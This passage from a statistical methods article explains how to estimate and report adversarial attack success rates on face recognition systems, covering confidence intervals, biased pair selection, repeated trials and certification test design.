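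The simpler Wald interval is best computed from the variance formula above. The paper's Wald expression for the false-accept rate omits a factor of 4 that appears in its theorem, which makes the interval half as wide as it should be.

### Six methods compared

Fogliato and colleagues compared two Wilson intervals with four bootstrap methods. They simulated 50 people with five images each, representing each person as a random list of 128 numbers and each image as that list plus its own random variation. They set thresholds that produced known error rates, repeated the test up to 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. The table gives the results for wrong acceptances.

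| Method | What it does | True FAR of 1% | True FAR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Counts all comparisons as independent | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Adjusted Wilson | Uses the effective sample size | About right | About right |
| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people with replacement and keeps each one's comparisons with everybody | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Draws people in the same way, then redraws the comparisons within each person's set | Too narrow | Too narrow |
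| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people with replacement and keeps only comparisons among those drawn | About right | Too wide |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random and multiplies the two weights in each comparison | About right | Too wide |

The subsets bootstrap resamples people on only one side of each comparison, while the other side always contains the full original set. When there are many people, the paper's formulas imply that this method captures a quarter of the true variance, so its intervals are half as wide as they should be. The two-level version was meant to fix this, but it also leaves out most of the covariance.

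The vertex bootstrap resamples the people on both sides of the pairs, so it can draw the same person twice. Comparing the two copies would not test different people, so Fogliato and colleagues use the overall error rate in place of that comparison. The double-or-nothing method avoids this problem because it never duplicates anyone.

The choice of interval method can change a conclusion. In one simulated comparison, two algorithms had the same true false-accept rate of 10%, but a reader using the naive, subsets or two-level intervals could have concluded that one was worse. When Fogliato and colleagues increased the number of people from 5 to 100, the naive interval's coverage fell, as the variance formula predicts, while the adjusted Wilson interval's stayed close to 95%.

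All the bootstrap methods did badly at a false-reject rate of 0.1%, because many simulated datasets had no errors at all.

The test on real data used MORPH, which contains about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. Fogliato and colleagues kept at most ten images per person, estimated the true error rates on half the data and repeatedly drew 50 people from the other half. The naive intervals were again too narrow at the larger error rates. The vertex and double-or-nothing intervals missed the true value too often at a false-accept rate of 0.01%, where the adjusted Wilson interval did better. But at a false-reject rate of 1%, every method they tested on MORPH, including the adjusted Wilson interval, missed the true value too often. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that different people's photographs may not be fully independent, for example because police took them on the same day with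 the same camera and lighting. Their estimates of the true rates were also uncertain.

They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval in general and accept the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps when the error rate is large relative to the sample size. They strongly advise against the other three methods. Attack success rates are often between 5% and 95%, far from the extremes where the bootstraps fail, so the main risk for an attack study is having too few people.

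### Adapting the methods to attacks

The formulas do not directly fit two features of attack studies. First, attacks have a direction. Altering Anna's photograph to pass as Ben is a different test from altering Ben's to pass as Anna, whereas the similarity of two unaltered images is the same in either order. Someone who is easy to imitate may be hard to disguise as another person. The correlation between two pairs can therefore depend on whether they share a target, share a source, or include one person who is the source in one pair and the target in the other.

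Second, the formula for $G$ people assumes that every combination is tested, but attack studies rarely test them all. There are 9,900 possible directed attacks among 100 people, and a study may run only 500 of them.

Fogliato and colleagues note that their variance estimate is a special case of a more general one by Fafchamps and Gubert, which can deal with both features. If $y_a$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $\hat p$ is the overall success rate on $n$ attacked pairs, the estimate is

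$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{(a,b)\ \text{with a person in common}} (y_a - \hat p)(y_b - \hat p)$$

The sum includes every combination of two attacks that the study ran and that have a person in common, whatever that person's role. It counts each of these combinations in both orders, and it also includes each attack combined with itself. Dividing $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by this variance gives an effective sample size for the Wilson interval.

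The estimate is reliable only with many people. For the five invented target rates, it gives a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 6.1 when calculated from the per-target rates. The Wilson interval would also use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.78. The per-target calculation is safer with so few targets.

### Resampling by person

A bootstrap can use the same information without a variance formula, as long as it resamples people instead of pairs:

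1. List every attacked pair with its outcome, the source person and the target person.
2. Identify who recurs. If only the target persons do, they are the units to resample. In a dodging study, each person is one unit. If people recur as both sources and targets, treat every person as a unit, whatever their role.
3. Draw as many units as the study contains, at random and with replacement, and note how often each one comes up.
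4. Give each attacked pair a weight equal to its unit's count. If both people in the pair are units, multiply their counts.
5. Divide the total weight of the successful pairs by the total weight of all pairs. This is the success rate for the resample.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Step 4 uses only attacked pairs, so it never compares a person with themselves and avoids the gaps that arise in the vertex bootstrap. When few pairs share people, however, multiplying two counts makes the interval too wide, and the adjusted Wilson interval is the better choice. The product of two counts has about three times the variance of a single count, so for fully independent pairs the interval would be about 1.7 times too wide.

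With very few units, the bootstrap instead gives intervals that are too narrow. For the five invented targets, it would give a margin of about 11 points instead of 17. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals were too narrow for small numbers of people.

Resampling by person also suits face de-identification, which alters images to prevent recognition while keeping other information, such as age or expression. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 99,928 images of only 2,069 people, or about 48 per person. The paper's privacy score compares each altered image with its original, so every comparison involves one person and step 4 needs only one count. If everyone had the average number of images, a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample size to about 30,000, which is still ample for an overall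 success rate because the benchmark includes so many people.

Small attack studies can often avoid reusing people when they choose their pairs. Fogliato and colleagues propose selecting pairs one at a time, always from the people used least so far, so that nobody appears twice until everyone has appeared once. LFW, which has 5,749 people according to Wei and colleagues, is large enough for a thousand independent impersonation pairs. Using that many target people could require a lot of computing for attacks that train a separate model for each one. However, Ahmadieh and Karimian already optimise every pair separately, so using 1,000 target people instead of five would have added little computing time.

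## How does the choice of pairs change the rate?

A study can use a thousand pairs with nobody in common and still report a misleading rate, because its way of choosing pairs may favour those on which the attack works. Suppose that a share $s_b$ of the chosen pairs belongs to group $b$, and that the attack succeeds at a rate $p_b$ in that group. As the number of pairs grows, the measured rate approaches

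$$\sum_b s_b\,p_b$$

The population rate is the same sum with $s_b$ replaced by $w_b$, each group's share of the population. The difference between the two sums is a systematic error, so adding pairs does not shrink it.

The table shows how common selection steps can move a rate, compared with a random draw from the same collection.

| Step | Impersonation rate | Dodging rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | No push, but the rate reflects the collection's mix of people | The same |
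| Matching the two people by sex or appearance | Up | No effect, since each pair shows one person |
| Dropping pairs the model already gets wrong | Down | Down |
| Dropping attacked images with no detected face | Up | Down if "no face" would count as a success, up if it would count as a failure |
| Removing people the model saw in training | Uncertain; probably down if the study resets the threshold | Probably up |

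### Pairs of people who look alike

An impersonation attack needs to change the attacker's embedding less when the two people already have similar embeddings. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can matter, although its model and attack are now only of historical interest. The attack shines infrared light, which cameras register but people cannot see, on the attacker's face. The researchers photographed three volunteers and compared them with the photographs in LFW. For each LFW photograph, they calculated whether some pattern of light would make FaceNet accept the volunteer as the person shown. FaceNet's threshold was a squared distance of 1.242. They grouped the photographs by their distance from the volunteer before the attack.

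| Distance before the attack | Equivalent cosine similarity | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.242 | Above 0.38 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 0.38 to 0.30 | 74.73% | 75.97% | 73.09% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 0.30 to 0.225 | 48.07% | 46.82% | 46.76% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 0.225 to 0.15 | 14.17% | 19.03% | 19.45% |
| Above 1.7 | Below 0.15 | Left out | Left out | Left out |

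The attack reduced the distance by about 0.23 on average for each volunteer, so it usually worked only on pairs that started less than 0.23 above the threshold. The success rate of over 70% in the paper's abstract applies only to the nearest group the study tested. The four victims in a test with the physical device also came from that group. The paper does not give the group sizes, so a reader cannot calculate an overall rate.

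Zhou and colleagues (2018) left out the nearest photographs because FaceNet already mistook the volunteer for those people. They left out the furthest because they thought an attacker would ask someone who looked more like the victim to carry out the attack instead. Excluding the furthest is reasonable for a claim about a gang that can choose which member to send, but it may leave out most of the population for a claim about a random attacker and a random victim. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent model in which about 99% of different-person pairs had a similarity below 0.11, which is a squared distance above 1.78. FaceNet arranges faces differently, so its share of distant pairs could be smaller.

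### Reweighting to a stated population

In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 80% of pairs of similar people, 40% of middling pairs and 10% of dissimilar pairs. A study with equal numbers of each finds a rate of 43%. But if 5% of the population's pairs are similar, 25% middling and 70% dissimilar, the true rate is

$$0.05 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 40\% + 0.70 \times 10\% = 21\%$$

The study's margin of error is at most 5.6 points with 300 pairs and at most 1.8 points with 3,000. Adding pairs narrows the margin, but the measured rate is still twice the true one.

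If the study reports its results by group, anyone can correct the figure by weighting each group's observed rate $\hat p_b$ by its population share. With $n_b$ independent pairs in group $b$, the corrected rate and its standard error are

$$\hat p_{\text{pop}} = \sum_b w_b\,\hat p_b \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{w_b^2\,\hat p_b(1-\hat p_b)}{n_b}}$$

With 100 pairs per group, the estimated rate in the example is 21%, plus or minus 4.8 points. The dissimilar group contributes about three-quarters of the variance because it makes up most of the population but only a third of the sample. Dividing the same 300 pairs in proportion to the population (15, 75 and 210) would reduce the margin to 4.1 points.

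Finding the share of pairs in each group takes little work because it requires no attacks. A team can draw 100,000 random pairs from the population it has in mind, compare the unaltered images and count how many fall into each group. It should set the group boundaries before attacking anything, since boundaries chosen afterwards can be made to fit the results.

Reweighting changes little when the groups have similar rates. Dai and colleagues used it to check software that had flagged 510 people in a face benchmark as probably also appearing in a training collection. A person inspected 100 of the flags, including more doubtful ones than a random draw would have. Of the 58 the inspector could judge, 40 were correct, or 69.0%. Weighting the groups of flags by their true sizes gave 69.2%.

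Weighting cannot reveal the success rate for a group that a study never tested, but we can sometimes put limits on that rate. As an invented example, suppose that 3% of all pairs fall into the nearest group that the infrared study tested, 12% into the next, 25% into the third and 60% into the distant group that it left out. The first volunteer's results for the three tested groups then contribute 11.6 percentage points to the overall rate. If the attack does no better on the distant group than on the third, where it succeeded 14.17% of the time, the distant group adds between 0 and 8.5 points. The overall rate would then be between about 12% and 20%, far below the 70% in the abstract.

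### Which photographs of the same person

The choice of photographs affects the success rate in dodging studies, as the choice of people does in impersonation studies, because some pairs of photographs are much more alike than others before the attack.

Dai and colleagues measured how much the choice of images can matter when the images are unaltered. They drew 150,000 people from a collection of web photographs and used four images of each. The average similarity between images of the same person was 0.601 when they picked the four at random and 0.772 when they took the first four in each person's folder, which tend to be more alike. At a false-accept rate of one in a million, the model wrongly rejected 18.52% of same-person pairs in the random selection and 0.85% in the first-four selection. The threshold was about 0.46 in both cases.

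They did not attack these images, but a dodging attack on the average pair would have to remove only 0.14 of similarity in the first selection and about 0.31 in the second. A study that takes the first two photographs in every folder is therefore likely to report a lower dodging rate than one that draws two at random, even if both use the same people, model and attack.

### Pairs the model already gets wrong

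Suppose that the attacked model gives the wrong answer on a share $e$ of the pairs before any attack, and that those answers stay wrong afterwards. The rate on all pairs and the rate on the pairs that the model first got right are then related by

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = e + (1-e)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{right first}}$$

The second rate is conditional because it covers only pairs the system got right before the attack. It measures how often the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the first rate measures how often the system is wrong after the attack.

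Filtering out pairs that the model got wrong before the attack changes the success rate only slightly for strong attacks but substantially for weak ones. One of Shapira and colleagues' models had a 2.6% error rate before the attack. At that error rate, a hypothetical dodging rate of 50% on all pairs would fall to 48.7% after filtering, while a rate of 5% would fall to 2.5%. Impersonation rates usually change less because a system accepts very few unaltered pairs of different people. Lookalikes are an exception because more of these pairs already score above the threshold.

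Filtering also removes some labelling mistakes. Dai and colleagues found the same image filed under two names in one large collection. If an impersonation study paired those two files as different people, the attack would count as a success even if the image were not altered.

Dong and colleagues filtered more strictly, using a pair against ArcFace only if SphereFace and CosFace also got it right. In an invented example with 1,000 same-person pairs, ArcFace gets 10 wrong, CosFace 15 and SphereFace 40. The joint filter removes at least 40 pairs, and ArcFace got at least 30 of those right. Those 30 probably include photos with awkward poses and poor lighting, so their ArcFace similarity scores may be only just above the threshold and easy to push below it. Removing them would lower the dodging rate on ArcFace by more than the formula predicts, because the formula covers only pairs that ArcFace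 got wrong.

A joint filter ensures that a study tests every model on the same pairs, but adding one weak model can change the rates of all the others. The filter also raises the average distortion that Dong and colleagues report, because it removes images that the model already gets wrong, which need no alteration and would have lowered the average.

### Images in which the software finds no face

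Filtering before the attack tends to remove profile views, dark pictures and partly covered faces, so the rate is measured on photographs that are clearer than is typical of the collection. Filtering after the attack is harder to justify, because the attack itself may have caused the detector to fail.

Whether a failure to detect a face counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to avoid being identified in surveillance video succeeds if the software finds no face. Zhou and colleagues (2018) counted this as a success, and their 100% dodging rate comes from a five-second video of one person in which the software detected no face in any frame. In an impersonation study it is a failure, because an attacker who is trying to get through a locked door by posing as someone else stays locked out if the software finds no face.

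Suppose a study attacks 500 images and the detector finds no face in 50 of them (all counts are invented). In a dodging study, the attack succeeds on 270 of the other 450. The rate is 60% if the study drops the 50 images, 64% if it counts them as successes and 54% if it counts them as failures. In an impersonation study with the same 500 images and 180 successes, dropping the 50 images instead of counting them as failures raises the rate from 36% to 40%.

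When it is unclear how to treat some cases, a study can report both extremes. Dai and colleagues did this for the 42 flags that their inspector could not judge, mostly because the training image showed no usable face. The share of correct flags was 69.2% without these 42, 50.7% if all of them were wrong and 79.5% if all were right.

### Sex and race

Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, tested whether attacks that hide a person's identity work equally well for everyone. They took 50 people from LFW for each of four race labels (Asian, Black, Indian and White) and two sex labels. Within each label, they paired every person with each of the other 49 as targets, making 2,450 pairs. They also paired each person with targets from a different label, making 2,250 pairs per race and 2,500 per sex.

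Recognition models place faces of the same race or sex closer together in the embedding space, even without being given those labels. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that making a face pass as someone from another group takes larger, more visible changes. If a study limits the size of the change, its impersonation rate should therefore be higher when it pairs people of the same race or sex.

They found that hiding the identity of a minority face takes stronger changes, especially against the commercial services Face++, Azure and AWS Rekognition, but that weaker changes are enough to make it pass as another person. Clustering may explain both results, since a minority face could be close to others in its own group and still be hard to move out of that group. Training methods meant to reduce bias narrowed the differences but did not remove them, and also made the models less accurate.

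*Fairly Private* (2023) also reports that algorithms that obscure sensitive parts of an image give unequal results across demographic groups. The evidence is weaker for skin colour and age. Race labels are a rough stand-in for skin colour, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not test age. The results for each label come from just 50 people, who appear in many pairs.

A collection's demographic make-up affects the rate even when pairs are drawn at random. If 80% of the people belong to one group and 20% to another, the chance that both people in a random pair come from the same group is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. With four groups of equal size, it is 25%. If an attack succeeded on 50% of same-group pairs and 30% of other pairs (invented rates), its success rate would be 43.6% on the first collection and 35% on the second.

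### People the model saw in training

Many training and test collections contain photographs of the same celebrities, so a model may be tested on people it has already learned to tell apart. Dai and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by keeping a model fixed and changing only the people in the test. They had trained the model on WebFace42M, which contains photographs of about two million people. An automated check flagged 88.6% of the 93,431 people in their test collection, MS1MV3, as also present in WebFace42M.

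They measured the false-reject rate first on everyone and then only on people the check had not flagged, after removing duplicates. Each time, they set the threshold to give the same false-accept rate.

| False-accept rate | False-reject rate, everyone | False-reject rate, unseen people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
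| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller number of people does not explain the increase, because across 20 random subsets of the same size, the false-reject rate at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%. The 19.14% figure is less certain than the others, with a 95% interval of 15.8% to 23.8%.

The false-reject rate increases for two reasons. First, photographs of a person unseen in training score as less alike, which multiplies the rate by about 3.4 even at the same threshold. Second, unseen people require a higher threshold. Training pushes apart the people it includes, which removes the most confusable pairs of different people, and those pairs determine the threshold needed for a false-accept rate of one in a million. That threshold was 0.34 with everyone included and 0.53 with only unseen people, and the rise multiplied the false-reject rate by another 4.1.

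Overlap can remain after attempts to remove it. The WebFace42M team said it had removed people who appear in IJB-C, a common benchmark, but the check still flagged 14.3% of IJB-C's subjects. Of those flags, 69.2% were correct, so the real overlap is about 9.9%. LFW, which many attack studies use, has almost no overlap with WebFace42M. However, Dai and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Haiyu Wu and colleagues that found 46.93% of LFW's people in MS1MV2, another widely used training collection.

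None of these tests involved an attack, so the increases in the table cannot be applied to attack success rates. Both causes do, however, make dodging harder for seen people. Their photographs start out more similar to each other, and a threshold set on them is lower, so the attack has to reduce the similarity further. Dodging rates measured on seen people are therefore probably too low for the general public.

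The effect on impersonation is less clear. A lower threshold is easier to reach, which would make rates measured on seen people too high, but this effect is small at less strict settings. At a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the two thresholds differed by only 0.01. Clean images also don't show whether an altered face moves more easily towards a person the model has seen or one it hasn't. Attacking one model on seen and unseen people at the same threshold would test this directly.

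### Random pairs and stress tests

Some studies choose extreme pairs to find out how badly a system can fail. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, used both random and extreme pairs and kept the results separate. They measured how well software can tell which of two people a generated image came from, using two face generators, FaceFusion and InstantID. Most of their tests used 400 people, who form 79,800 pairs.

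To describe typical pairs, the researchers shuffled the list and took the first 100. Across eight combinations of generator, dataset and recognition model, the median of one separation score was between 0.22 and 0.48. The highest score among 500 pairs was between 0.41 and 0.72. The maximum tends to rise as researchers search more pairs, so it is a poor measure of how common high-scoring pairs are.

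For a stricter test, they used 70% of each person's images to find the five most distinguishable of the 100 pairs, then tested those five on the remaining images. They call the selected pairs "stress tests, not a prevalence estimate". Testing on new images matters because an extreme result is usually partly due to chance, which does not carry over to new images. However, splitting the images leaves fewer for the final test. On CelebA, 11 of the 20 selected pairs produced no errors, but each person had only 9 or 10 test images. After a correction for testing 40 pairs at once, the true error rates for those 11 pairs could still have been above 50%.

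Researchers can build a stress test from the most similar pairs of different people, as long as they rank pairs by the similarity of the unaltered images and not by whether the attack worked. Successes on such pairs prove that a weakness exists but don't show how often an attacker would find it. If the attack instead fails on every one of 300 independent pairs of close lookalikes, its true success rate on such pairs is probably below 1%. The rate should be no higher on random pairs, provided that success falls with distance as it did in the infrared study. To estimate the overall rate, researchers can also attack a random sample of the remaining pairs and weight each result by its group's share of the whole population of pairs.

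## What do repeated trials add?

Most digital studies try the attack only once on each pair, so they cannot distinguish an attack that works half the time on every pair from one that always works on half the pairs. Both have a success rate of 50%. Repeating the attack on each pair separates the two cases and makes the rate somewhat more precise. But repeats are a poor substitute for new pairs, and a study that counts every trial as a separate pair reports a margin of error that is too narrow.

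### What each kind of repetition samples

| Repetition | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | The random numbers that the attack uses | People, photographs and models |
| Restart | The point from which the attack begins its search | People, photographs and models |
| Further photographs | Pose, light, expression and age | The two people |
| Video frames | Camera noise and small movements | The person, the session and usually the light |
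| New physical presentation | How the attacker stands or holds an object before the camera | The person and the object |
| New copy of the object | Small differences in manufacture | The person and the method of manufacture |

A new seed can change the result only if the attack uses random numbers. If the attack always makes the same calculation, ten runs on the same two photographs produce the same image ten times.

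Attacks often include restarts. An attacker may start the search from ten points and submit only the most promising image. Those ten searches count as one trial because the recognition system receives one image.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The five-second video that Zhou and colleagues (2018) used for their 100% dodging rate would contain 150 frames at 30 frames per second, but all of them record one presentation by one person. Measuring how much presentations vary requires the person to walk away, come back and face the camera again.

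### Variation between pairs and within a pair

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single trial succeeds on pair $i$, and let $p$ be the average of $p_i$ over the population of pairs. The variation between pairs, $B$, is the variance of $p_i$ across pairs. The variation within a pair, $W$, is the average over pairs of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the variance of a single trial's outcome on pair $i$. $B$ and $W$ add up to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single trial on a randomly drawn pair.

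Averaging $k$ trials on one pair divides only the second part by $k$. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs then divides everything by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{B + W/k}{n}$$

Suppose $B = 0.15$ and $W = 0.10$. Their sum is 0.25, which implies a success rate of 50%.

| Pairs | Trials per pair | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.8 points |
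| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Ten trials on each of 200 pairs take as many attacks as one trial on each of 2,000 pairs, but give a standard error two and a half times as large. By the design effect, the repeated trials give about the same precision as one trial on each of 312 independent pairs.

How the total divides into $B$ and $W$ depends on what changes between trials. If only the random seed changes, differences between good and bad photographs stay in $B$, where more trials cannot reduce them. Using new photographs of the same two people moves those differences into $W$. If an attack uses no random numbers, repeating it on the same photographs gives $W = 0$ and adds no information.

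Scoring more frames from the same presentation reduces only part of the 0.10. Suppose that 0.08 comes from differences between presentations and 0.02 from differences between frames of one presentation. Scoring a hundred frames instead of one then nearly removes the 0.02 but does not change the 0.08.

Two trials per pair are enough to estimate $W$. The chance that they give different results for pair $i$ is $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so $W$ is estimated as half the share of pairs with one success and one failure. If 20% of pairs give mixed results, $W$ is 0.10, and subtracting it from $p(1-p)$ gives $B$. As with several photographs per person, it is safest to compute a confidence interval from the pairs' averages, because their spread includes both kinds of variation.

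Some random choices affect every pair at once. For example, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained one attack network for all five of their target people, and training it again from a new seed could raise or lower the success rate across all the pairs. If the rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the standard error for 2,000 pairs and one training run would be 3.2 points instead of 1.1. Adding pairs would hardly reduce that error, so the team would have to train the network several times and average the rates.

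### Success per attempt and success within several attempts

A phone or a bank may let someone try again after a rejection. The relevant figure for such a system is the share of pairs on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts on a given pair are independent, that share is the average over pairs of

$$1 - (1-p_i)^k$$

The average success rate per attempt does not determine this figure. The three invented populations in the next table all have an average rate of 20% per attempt.

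| Population | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| Half the pairs succeed 40% of the time, the rest never | 20% | 39% | 46% | 50% |
| A fifth of the pairs always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A study with one trial per pair would report about 20% for all three populations. With two trials per pair, the two results would differ for 32% of pairs in the first population, 24% in the second and none in the third. A study therefore needs repeated trials to support any claim about repeated attempts. Replacing every $p_i$ in the formula with the average single-attempt rate assumes the first population, which is the worst case for the defender.

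The attempts also have to resemble those an attacker would make. Submitting one file ten times counts as a single attempt if the model always gives the same output for the same file. Ten presentations to a camera may differ, but they differ less if the attacker makes them all within a minute under the same lamp.

### Reporting the best run

Suppose a team runs a randomised attack ten times on the same 200 pairs and reports only the highest rate. Because the pairs are fixed, the runs differ only through $W$, and the standard deviation between them is $\sqrt{W/n}$, or 2.2 points with the invented values above. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a true rate of 50% would typically be reported as about 53.4%. With 20 pairs, it would be reported as about 61%.

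The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume that nobody chose the run by its result, so the published interval would not reflect the bias. Reporting the mean of all ten runs removes it. If the team wants to report a single run, it can name that run before seeing any scores.

Choosing the best run separately for each pair inflates the rate much more. A pair then counts as a success if any of its ten runs worked, so the result is the ten-attempt rate from the previous table, mislabeled as a single-attempt rate. In the first population, this would raise the reported rate from 20% to 89%.

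A study may pick the best of several candidate images and count one trial if an attacker could make the same choice before querying the attacked model. For example, an attacker can compare ten candidates on a surrogate model and submit only the best. If the study instead picks the best of the ten by their scores on the attacked model, it has used ten queries and should report them.

### Many trials on few people

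The number of trials can obscure how many people were tested. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) tested impersonation with ten pairs of people and ten pairs of photographs for each, or 100 trials. The success rates were 74%, 85% and 69% on three online services and 62% on a commercial system from SenseTime.

The standard error of the 69% success rate would be 4.6 points if all ten pairs of people were equally easy to attack, and 14.6 points if the attack always worked on some pairs and never on the others. If $B$ again makes up 60% of the total variance, the standard error is 11.7 points. The 95% margin is then about 26 points, using Student's t-distribution because there are only ten pairs.

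Results may well vary widely between people in this study. Tang and colleagues adapted their surrogate models separately to each attacker and victim, using extra photographs of both. All ten trials on a pair of people therefore used the same adapted models, and an unlucky adaptation could have spoiled all ten.

In an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues used 600 pairs of photographs, again from only ten pairs of people, and reported a success rate of 49.8%. With $B = 0.15$ and $W = 0.10$, increasing the number of photographs per pair from ten to 60 would reduce the standard error only from 12.6 to 12.3 points.

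Frearson and Nguyen (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, tested a laser spot on the face of one person, Frearson. They reported success rates of 80% from the front, 70% from the left and 60% from the right, with ten tests at each angle. $B$ cannot be estimated from one person, and more tests on him would not show how the attack works on anyone else.

They also defined success differently from an ASR, counting any fall in the recognition system's confidence, whether or not its answer changed. Slight movement without the laser also lowered confidence, by 19.77% in one frontal example. If the laser had no effect and movement was equally likely to raise or lower confidence, eight or more falls in ten tests would occur about 5% of the time.

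Frearson and Nguyen chose the ten tests from a pool of 60, selecting those in which the face had moved least between the two photographs. This criterion is sensible if the person applying it cannot see the scores. Otherwise, it could introduce the same bias as choosing the best run.

### How certification tests count people and attempts

Biometric laboratories call a physical attack on the camera a presentation attack. The attacker holds up or wears an instrument, such as a printed photograph or a mask. Instruments made by the same method form a species. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out principles for testing defences against such attacks and reporting the results. Its main measure for complete verification systems is the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts, computed separately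 for each species because a single average could hide one that nearly always works.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets specific numbers for applying these principles. The alliance, an industry association, certifies biometric sign-in systems and software that compares a selfie with an identity document. Its laboratories make one instrument for each combination of 15 people and 14 species and carry out ten transactions with each instrument, for 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total.

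A transaction can include several attempts. The tester presents the instrument until the system accepts it or the allowed attempts run out, so the success rate already measures success within $k$ attempts, where the vendor sets $k$. If the system fails to capture a usable face, the transaction counts as a failed attack.

Sign-in systems may accept at most 22 of the 150 transactions for any species (a 15% limit) at the lower certification levels and 10 (a 7% limit) at the higher ones. Software for checking identity documents must meet the 7% limit for each species and may accept at most 84 of the 2,100 transactions overall (4%).

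The 10 acceptances with which a system can still pass could be spread across the 15 people in very different ways. In one invented case, the system accepts all ten transactions for one person and none for the other 14. In another, it accepts one transaction for each of ten people. The acceptance rate is 6.7% in both cases, but the standard error calculated from the 15 people's individual rates is 6.7 percentage points in the first and 1.3 in the second. Treating the 150 transactions as independent would give 2.0 points for both.

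The two cases also carry different risks if an attacker can try again. FIDO requires document-checking software to limit users to five transactions, although laboratories switch this limit off during tests. If the observed rates were the true ones, an attacker with five transactions would succeed for 6.7% of people in the first case and about 27% in the second. A table of results by person would show this difference, which the pass mark does not capture.

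For ordinary false rejections, FIDO Alliance prescribes a bootstrap that draws people first and then transactions within each person. The upper bound of the resulting 80% confidence interval must meet the requirement. For presentation attacks, only the raw count has to meet it. FIDO Alliance notes that vendors are likely to aim well below the maximum allowed rate because results vary from one test to the next.

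Ten transactions with one instrument show how results vary with the way it is presented, and FIDO asks testers to allow for natural variation. Because each person normally has only one instrument per species, the repeated trials don't show how results vary with the way instruments are made. A badly made mask could fail all ten times and make the system look safer than it is, so laboratories must check the quality of each instrument before using it.

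A recent commercial test was smaller. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*, the laboratory BixeLab tested Verichains' TrueID software with 100 attack transactions from four attack species and 40 genuine presentations by eight people. If the attacks imitated the same eight people, each person accounts for 12 or 13 of them.

Suppose that none of 100 such attacks succeeded. If the 100 pairs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 3%. But if an attack either always works on a person or never does, the test contains only eight independent results, and the upper limit on the share of vulnerable people is 31%. With FIDO's 15 people, the limit is 18%.

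### Dividing a budget between pairs and repeats

Repeats make sense when a new pair is expensive and another trial is cheap. Let $c_p$ be the cost of adding a pair and $c_t$ the cost of each trial. The budget is then $C = n(c_p + kc_t)$. Solving for $n$ and putting it into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{(B + W/k)(c_p + kc_t)}{C} = \frac{Bc_p + Wc_t + kBc_t + Wc_p/k}{C}$$

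Only the last two terms depend on $k$. One grows with $k$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_p\,W}{c_t\,B}}$$

For a digital attack on public photographs, loading and comparing the unaltered images for each new pair might take one second (an invented figure). The strongest earlier attack that Shapira and colleagues ran took 79 seconds per image. With $B = 0.15$ and $W = 0.10$, the formula gives $k = 0.09$. Since a pair needs at least one trial, the team should run one trial per pair and spend the rest of its budget on new pairs.

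The answer changes if the attack requires preparation for each pair of people, as it did for Tang and colleagues. In an invented example where adapting the models takes ten hours and attacking another pair of photographs takes one minute, the best number of repeats would be 20. So their ten photographs per pair of people may have been a reasonable use of computing time, even though ten pairs of people were too few for a precise rate.

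Suppose that in a physical test it takes three hours to recruit a person and make an instrument, and each presentation takes two minutes. With the same $B$ and $W$, the best number of presentations is $\sqrt{60}$, or about eight. The table shows what a laboratory could do with 98 hours. All figures are invented.

| Presentations per person | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8.8 points |
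| 8 | 30 | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 29 | 7.4 points |
| 50 | 21 | 8.5 points |

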